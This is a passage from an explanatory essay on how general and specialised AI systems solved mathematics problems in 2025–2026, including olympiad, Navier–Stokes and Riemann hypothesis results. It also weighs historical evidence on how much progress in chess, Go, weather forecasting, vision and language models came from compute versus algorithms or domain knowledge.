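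### General models at the 2025 olympiad

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Scientific American reports that the model worked in the same two sessions as the students, without the internet or any mathematical software. Three former medallists marked its proofs, which it wrote in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same score with a version of its general model Gemini.

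Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that three researchers spent two months on the final sprint, building on work by other OpenAI teams. The main change was to let the model think for hours instead of seconds. On the hardest problem, the model stated that it had no answer. OpenAI described its training as general-purpose reinforcement learning. Google, however, gave Gemini a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general advice on olympiad questions, so at least one of the two systems used domain knowledge.

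Specialised systems improved over the same year. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists a gold-level result for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver-level one for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both of which wrote their proofs in Lean. The general models had therefore caught up with the best specialised systems but not overtaken them. They also no longer needed a person to translate the questions or extra days to answer them. An olympiad is an easier test than research because every problem already has a known short solution.

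### One prompt or thousands of agents

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. Each solution cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased general model. One agent with one prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

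*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts those three hours into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. It classifies about 63 percent of the results as full solutions and 27 percent as settling special cases. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by trying many possibilities. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by late November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

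The average covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used as much compute as a success, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. They produced about 234 full solutions, or one per 17 attempts, so each solution cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000. Failures may well use more compute than successes, since a model that hasn't found a proof tends to keep searching. Even so, a solution is cheap compared with months of a mathematician's time.

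The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by forming a singularity in finite time. The question was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their solution after 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. The solution used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as the average October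 result. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, it would have cost about $6.5 million. The whole effort, which also covered other famous problems, used 300 billion tokens, which Willison values at $15 million.

People made an important contribution by choosing the target. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumour is useful to a laboratory, because it is evidence that spending a lot of money on a problem is likely to produce a result. The rumour came from work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before the two published it,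 though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of Codex helped improve its models. In November the pair announced a stronger result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*, and its error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. The hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the error is never much larger than the square root of *x*.

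OpenAI's October release included a large step in this direction, a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to about *x*^(7/8). Ignoring smaller factors, the error for primes below 10^24 could be as large as 10^21, whereas the full hypothesis allows only 10^12. Leech and colleagues point out that this result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more than three hours of compute.

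On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a related family of functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean community confirmed the proof a day later. Nobody could have weakened the statement to make the proof easier, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the whole proof with Lean's kernel and an independently written one, and neither found an error.

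The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov developed in the late 1960s for a simpler setting, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at each solution. The number of times it vanishes at a point is called its multiplicity there. A nonzero polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes *m* times at each solution, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. For example, a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 50 allow at most 20 solutions.

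Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge explains how the proof gets around this. The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift substitutes for one unit of multiplicity. To study primes up to a size *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected other number theorists to "fall out of their chairs" at this.

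#### What the proof cost

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has said how much compute the work took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, guesses that it took at least 1,000 times as much as its writer had used on a smaller problem. The smaller problem cost $1,300, so the work would have cost over a million dollars, but only the size of the output supports this guess.

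The proof's size does give a minimum cost. If a line of Lean takes about 15 tokens, writing out the published proof once takes about 260 million tokens, or $13,000 at $50 per million. The draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a similar number of tokens. Failed attempts and unpublished reasoning add to the total and could multiply it by ten or by ten thousand.

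Much of that output was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Finding a proof can therefore take far more output than the proof needs, so the length of a first version is a poor measure of how hard the idea was.

#### How much Alpöge's guidance mattered

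In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He also points to Lean and to Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a remarkable use of brute force that led to little else.

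Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He chose to combine two ideas from a much simpler problem, one of which was very new, and found the setting in number theory where they might work together. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of suggestions like the chain of lifts. Alpöge's contribution was to find the right direction. Its value is hard to judge because the direction takes only a few sentences to write down, yet without it the model might have searched for a very long time in the wrong place.

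Events earlier in the year support Marcus up to a point. In August, Howlett (2026) reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's large effort in September targeted every prize problem then open, including the Riemann hypothesis, but did not prove it. An expert and a model working together succeeded about six weeks after OpenAI's October results, which were the first entry in Alpöge's timeline. However, the models were improving from month to month, so the failures in August and September don't show that a later model would have needed the expert.

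Expertise without AI had not been enough either. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Marcus's point about Lean and Mathlib is stronger for checking proofs than for finding them. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof, and the olympiad models of 2025 worked without Lean. But a program that can check its work automatically has an unlimited source of reliable rewards for training, which few other fields offer. The comparison with Deep Blue fits less well, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people use for many other things.

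### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. The line through two such solutions meets the curve at a third point, which is another fractional solution. A finite number of special solutions produce only one another when combined this way. The rank of a curve is the number of further, independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank.

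In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard University found a curve of rank at least 28 by searching a family of curves that share many independent solutions by construction, rather than testing curves at random. He used a quick calculation with remainders after division by small primes to pick out the curves that probably had extra independent solutions, and ran a full search only on those. In 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using the same technique raised it to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

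This is close to a pure example of the narrow route. People already had the method, it works only for this problem, and the AI helped them apply it further. Three steps in four months is fast, given that the previous step took 18 years. Elkies's technique doesn't fully count as neglected, though, because he and Klagsbrun had used it only two years earlier. The records also don't settle the main question of whether rank has a limit. A curve of rank 32 proves that any limit is at least 32, but no number of further examples could prove that there is none.

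### General ability, old techniques or expert guidance

These cases allow three explanations of the progress in 2026, and each fits some of them better than others.

If the models have more general mathematical ability, one model should succeed in many areas with little preparation for each. The October results fit this prediction, since they cover most broad areas of mathematics and nearly all came from a single prompt. The ability still comes partly from domain knowledge, because language models learn from most published mathematics and developers train them heavily on problems whose answers they can check. But nobody had to build a separate system for each of the 372 problems, the way Trinh and colleagues built one for geometry.

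Another possibility is that the model mostly applied known techniques to problems that few people had worked on. Mathematics has thousands of open problems and few specialists in each area, so there are probably many problems on which no one has tried the method that would solve them. A model trained on the literature of every field could find those methods. Even OpenAI's result on the zeta function partly fits this explanation. Leech and colleagues note that its paper proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

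However, the model seems to have done better on famous problems than on the full set, which counts against neglect as the main explanation. Its successes include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems. That is a success rate of at least 18 percent, since OpenAI may not have tried all 500, compared with about 9 percent over all 4,000 problems. The comparison is rough because an AI system compiled the list and OpenAI spent more compute on at least one of the famous problems. The known methods may be the more important half of the explanation, since mathematicians also solve famous problems by combining old methods in new ways.

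Expert guidance is the best explanation for why the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November rather than later, but it can't explain most of the October results. Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's repeated guidance over months with results that mostly took one prompt. The Navier–Stokes problem is an intermediate case. A mathematician guided a model to a breakthrough on it over almost a year, and OpenAI's agents found their own solution in four days, after hearing that one existed.

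A cleaner test would give the same model the same problem with different amounts of guidance: only the problem statement, Alpöge's choice of direction, or his full series of interventions. With enough repetitions, the difference in tokens per proof would measure the expert's contribution. The test would need problems that are still open and a model whose training data does not cover the proofs, and each published proof makes these conditions harder to meet.

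### Training compute and compute per proof

The figures that laboratories quote for these results nearly all concern inference and leave out training.

AlphaProof is the system for which both training and inference compute are known. Its main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, according to Thomas Hubert and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Nature*. The hardest problems then took hundreds of TPU-days each, because the system trained itself again on variations of each problem. That extra training counts as inference compute here because it must be repeated for every new problem. At an illustrative price of $2 per TPU-hour, the main training phase would cost about $3.8 million, and every 100 TPU-days on a problem would cost another $4,800.

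| System and task | Training compute | Compute per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, hardest olympiad problems | about 80,000 TPU-days | hundreds of TPU-days |
| OpenAI's internal model, average October result | not published | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| OpenAI's internal model, Navier–Stokes | not published | about 130 billion output tokens |
| Claude with Alpöge, Riemann hypothesis | not published | not published |

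The general model's successes cost less on average than AlphaProof's hardest olympiad problems, although it was working on open research questions. But its training cost far more. As another illustration, if training cost $1 billion, charging all of it to the 372 results would add $2.7 million to each, thousands of times the cost of inference. OpenAI didn't build the model only for mathematics, however, and if mathematics accounts for 1 percent of its use, the training cost falls to $27,000 per result. That is still more than most estimates of the inference cost, even with failed attempts included.

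Mathematics also differs from most uses of AI because a theorem needs proving only once. Someone who wants one proof cannot spread the cost of a specialised model over later uses, so it makes sense to rent a general model and pay for a lot of inference. This favours general models for isolated research problems and specialised ones for families of similar problems, such as olympiad geometry, where Wu's method needs no training.

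## Historical records of performance and compute

Historical records cover decades, so they show how performance changed as computers became faster, whereas experiments and contests compare systems that exist at about the same time. A researcher collects the performance and compute use of programs from many years and fits a line through the points. The improvement that follows the line is attributed to compute, and the rest to everything else. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't account for.

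The remainder includes better general algorithms, more data and measurement error, so it does not measure domain knowledge alone. The share credited to compute is also unreliable, because programmers improve their software while chips are also improving. Suppose that chess computers become ten times as fast every seven years, that the extra speed adds 120 Elo points, and that better software adds another 120 over the same period. A fitted line would then show a gain of 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute and leave almost nothing for software. To separate the two effects, researchers need cases where only one changed.

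### Five fields over several decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put together such records for five fields. Their chess data begin with a program from 1957, the first in their history that could play a full game. For weather they used temperature forecasts from the American weather agency NOAA, for protein folding the scores from a blind prediction contest, and for oil the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells. They then fitted the formula

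performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

in which *b* is the gain from ten times as much compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | error lower by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 51% |
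| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

In each field, steady gains needed exponential growth in compute. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in compute, that improvement takes about 300 million times as much compute. Part of the reason is that halving the size of a weather model's grid cells in all three dimensions multiplies the calculation by eight.

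The exponential pattern also depends on how performance is measured. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. In chess, those odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.6, an ordinary diminishing return. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which matched the records about as well. In Go, compute explained 63 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the ratings, so even the low end of the 49 to 94 percent range depends on the choice of formula.

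The researchers argue that compute caused the gains rather than merely accompanying them. NOAA tests whether a longer calculation improves its forecasts before it pays for a faster computer. IBM's engineers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in the speed of their chess machine, close to the 242 in the historical record. This is good evidence that compute helped a great deal, but weaker evidence of exactly how much of the gains it caused. The researchers credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

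In Go, it is hard to define how much of the progress came from compute. Monte Carlo tree search, which greatly improved Go programs in 2006, makes good use of extra processors. MoGo's developers ran their program on supercomputers two years later, and by 2016 AlphaGo was using very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had used in 1997. Because the search method and the extra compute each made the other more useful, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between them.

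The records for protein folding and oil are the weakest. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the protein contest and could work out the compute for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. Their estimates for BP imply that growing compute raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points a year, while the exhaustion of easy sites lowered it by 14. Over twenty years, each trend would total 200 points or more, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The estimate of 43 points can't hold over such a long range. Because both trends are steady, a small error in the estimate of one also changes the estimate of the other.

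### Deep Blue's speed and its chess knowledge

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by one point in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two. If each tenfold increase in positions examined were worth 242 Elo points, Deep Blue should have been nearly 2,000 points stronger. Kasparov made up almost all of that difference through his judgement of which moves deserved attention and how good the resulting positions were.

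Deep Blue also had a lot of chess knowledge, including the roughly 8,000 features for judging a position that Nielsen describes. Its engineers tried to include every evaluation term they found in chess books, and added others to correct known weaknesses of computer players. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, list its complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success, along with its special chips, its parallel design, and search extensions, which look further ahead along selected lines of play.

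The Deep Blue team built much of the machine's chess knowledge into its chips. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes speed as secondary, though still important. Each of the 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the machine could in principle have searched about a billion. It averaged 200 million, a fifth of that. The chips were fast because they could only play chess, which makes them a domain-specific technique as well as a source of compute.

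Thompson and colleagues measured compute in chess by the number of positions a program examines each second. Each position counts the same whether the program evaluates it using ten features or thousands. The measure would also make AlphaZero appear to use a thousandth of Stockfish's compute, although AlphaZero ran a large neural network for each evaluation.

Sutton describes Deep Blue as a victory for massive search, while Nielsen describes it as a mixture of search and knowledge. The historical record can't settle this disagreement because it contains no version of Deep Blue without the features that encoded chess knowledge. Testing such a version would have shown how much extra speed was needed to make up for the missing knowledge. Wu later ran experiments of this kind on KataGo.

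### Measuring algorithms on fixed hardware

Running old and new programs on the same computer is a simple way to separate the effects of software and hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite one such test, which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory and with far less hardware. Old programs also play much better on new machines, but better software alone could have replaced a supercomputer. That is hard to see from a regression that attributes all but 12 percent of the variation to compute.

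*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic-problem solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers), and some forms of machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper defines algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of hardware. Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two-thirds of the combined gain, well below its 88 percent share in the chess regression.

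Grace describes the data as often noisy, and the choice of domains may overstate algorithmic progress. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, notes in its summary that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, while other optimisation problems made less consistent progress. It also says that nobody had updated the data since 2013, although progress in machine learning had sped up.

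The similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms may have a common cause. Some algorithms are too slow to be useful until computers reach a certain speed, so faster hardware can bring an algorithm into use years after its publication. The earlier test based on three dates allows for such delays, which aren't neglect.

Grace's algorithmic gains also come from both general and domain-specific techniques. A better logic solver can help with many problems that people translate into logic, while a better way to factor numbers is useful for little else. Her totals therefore don't show how much each kind of technique contributed.

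### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Sutton's history of computer vision describes a field that abandoned hand-designed features for learning. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) looks for this change in papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference. Three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read the titles and abstracts of about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024. They scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions:

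- whether it relied on learning or on human engineering;
- whether it used search or hand-written rules of thumb;
- whether it could benefit from more compute;
- whether its approach was general or specific;
- whether it followed basic principles of computation or imitated human thinking.

Scores for learning and use of compute rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise in the same way, although search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

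The total score was only weakly associated with citations. It explained less than 5 percent of the variation in citations in 12 of the 20 years, and the highest figure was 17 percent, in 2015. For papers from 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20 percent more citations, while for papers from 2021 there was no clear association.

The method probably exaggerates the trend towards Sutton's principles. The language models' instructions described the bitter lesson and gave neural networks and deep learning as examples of learning, so a paper could score well just by using a neural network. No human expert checked the scores. The three models' scores mostly agreed, but the models could share the same bias. The study is reasonable evidence that vision researchers changed direction. However, it contains no measurements of accuracy or compute, and citations reflect fashion as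 well as merit, so it can't show that general methods caused the field's progress.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain in efficiency by removing improvements from small models.

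Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. This difference is a reason for caution about other figures that come from multiplying separate effects, including the ninefold speedup from KataGo's additions. Even with published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data and tokenisers (the programs that divide text into pieces), the total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

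They found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at several sizes. At one level of error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. At a lower level of error, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer had a better scaling exponent, so its advantage grew with the budget. Extended to a typical large training budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the estimates are:

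| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The better balance came from a 2022 finding that developers had been putting too much of their extra compute into model size and should increase size and data at the same rate. The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

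Neither change contains knowledge of any particular subject. In this record, most of the progress that compute alone doesn't explain came from better general methods, which supports Sutton. Developers had to spend a lot on compute to get most of the benefit from the new algorithms, which helps explain why the effects of compute and algorithms are so hard to separate. Developers with small budgets gained much less. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency perhaps 20 times over the period, less than the 32 times that ten years of Moore's law would bring. A small group therefore has more reason to try saving compute through domain knowledge.

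The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer to reach the same performance at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore doesn't improve relative to an ordinary transformer after the initial factor of two, but becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM.

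These results rely on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The two main changes still account for more than half of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, but the multipliers could change a lot. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning at each size, as it did in the 2017 retest by Melis and colleagues. Ho and colleagues had used published results to fit models that allowed scaling exponents to change over time, and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the difference directly, though only at small scale. Their experiments also left out changes in training data, one of the main ways people put domain knowledge into language models.

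*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large budgets and illustrates an extreme case with a simple formula,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 5, capability is 25. Doubling *A* changes nothing, while doubling *T* raises capability to 100. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because budgets were growing, so those were the algorithms they looked for. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more that work well at small scale. The historical record can't test this, because budgets never stopped growing.

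### The systems that make the headlines

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years for systems from 1959 to 2012. Most of the growth after 2012 came from using more chips in parallel and spending more money.

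OpenAI chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate it. Those criteria suit a study of the systems that used the most compute, but they make the list a poor guide to how much compute progress requires. An important solution to a narrow problem fails the second criterion if it used little compute. The third excludes whole fields in which researchers rarely report their compute, such as protein folding, where only five of 200 papers were usable. General methods applied to very hard problems are more likely to meet all three. The measured growth rate also depended heavily on the large AlphaGo projects at the end of the series.

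OpenAI's appendix lists important results that needed little compute. Training the original transformer in 2017 took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one 20,000th of what AlphaGo Zero used that year. The widely used Adam optimiser took less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days, and the first generative adversarial networks took less than 0.006. Pluribus's training run, which cost $144, would also have been too small for the main list.

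Not all of these low-compute results support domain-specific techniques. The transformer and Adam are general methods, and developers later used both in some of the most compute-intensive models ever trained. A general method can take very little compute to demonstrate at first, even if using it to solve the hardest problems takes a great deal. Lists of headline systems include the later, larger training runs but omit those first demonstrations.

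### A forecast that costs would favour specialised methods

Carey (2018) warned within months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that OpenAI's trend looked too expensive to last. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost in detail in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips. Had the trend held, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train, and by June 2026 a single model would have cost more than US annual GDP. Halving the price of compute every two years would have delayed that point by only eleven months. Chips would have run out sooner, since by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every graphics processor in every data centre for three years.

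Lohn and Musser concluded that the growth trend in training compute would break within two or three years, if it had not already. They thought better algorithms were unlikely to make up the difference. Between 2012 and 2018, algorithmic improvements had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000. They therefore expected AI research to rely increasingly on methods and hardware tailored to particular applications. They cited AlphaFold, which trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs at a likely cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

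AlphaFold is also among the systems from which Thompson and colleagues conclude that protein folding depends on compute. Training it cost much less than the millions spent on GPT-3, but used tens of thousands of times as much compute as the smallest protein system in their data. Its success therefore doesn't clearly favour either route. The figure for its final training run also leaves out the years of research behind its specialised design.

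The first part of the forecast was right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days. If the old trend had continued from Lohn and Musser's figure for the end of 2021, the largest run in mid-2025 would have needed about 5 billion petaflop/s-days, roughly 900 times as much.

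Growth in training compute slowed much less than Lohn and Musser seem to have expected. Training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Lohn and Musser described a future model that would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Grok 4 used about 13 times that much compute. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

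Companies met the rising costs largely by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. It also reported that the cost of compute was falling quickly but usage was growing faster, so the total bill kept rising.

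Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate it doubles every nine months, the same as in the faster case of the earlier example of how long a head start lasts. Total capacity is only a rough guide to training budgets because companies also use these chips to run finished models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models.

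Money could still become the limit that Lohn and Musser predicted. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or use their savings to keep building at the same pace. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

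The predicted move towards applications has partly happened, but within general models. Lohn and Musser expected developers to adapt large models to specific uses, as OpenAI had done with its programming model Codex. Ng describes companies now doing much the same by preparing data on particular subjects. Training compute has kept growing alongside this work.

Specialised tools also remain common in science. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. These counts don't measure how much either kind of tool contributed, since a biologist may use a language model to edit a paper and AlphaFold to produce its main result.
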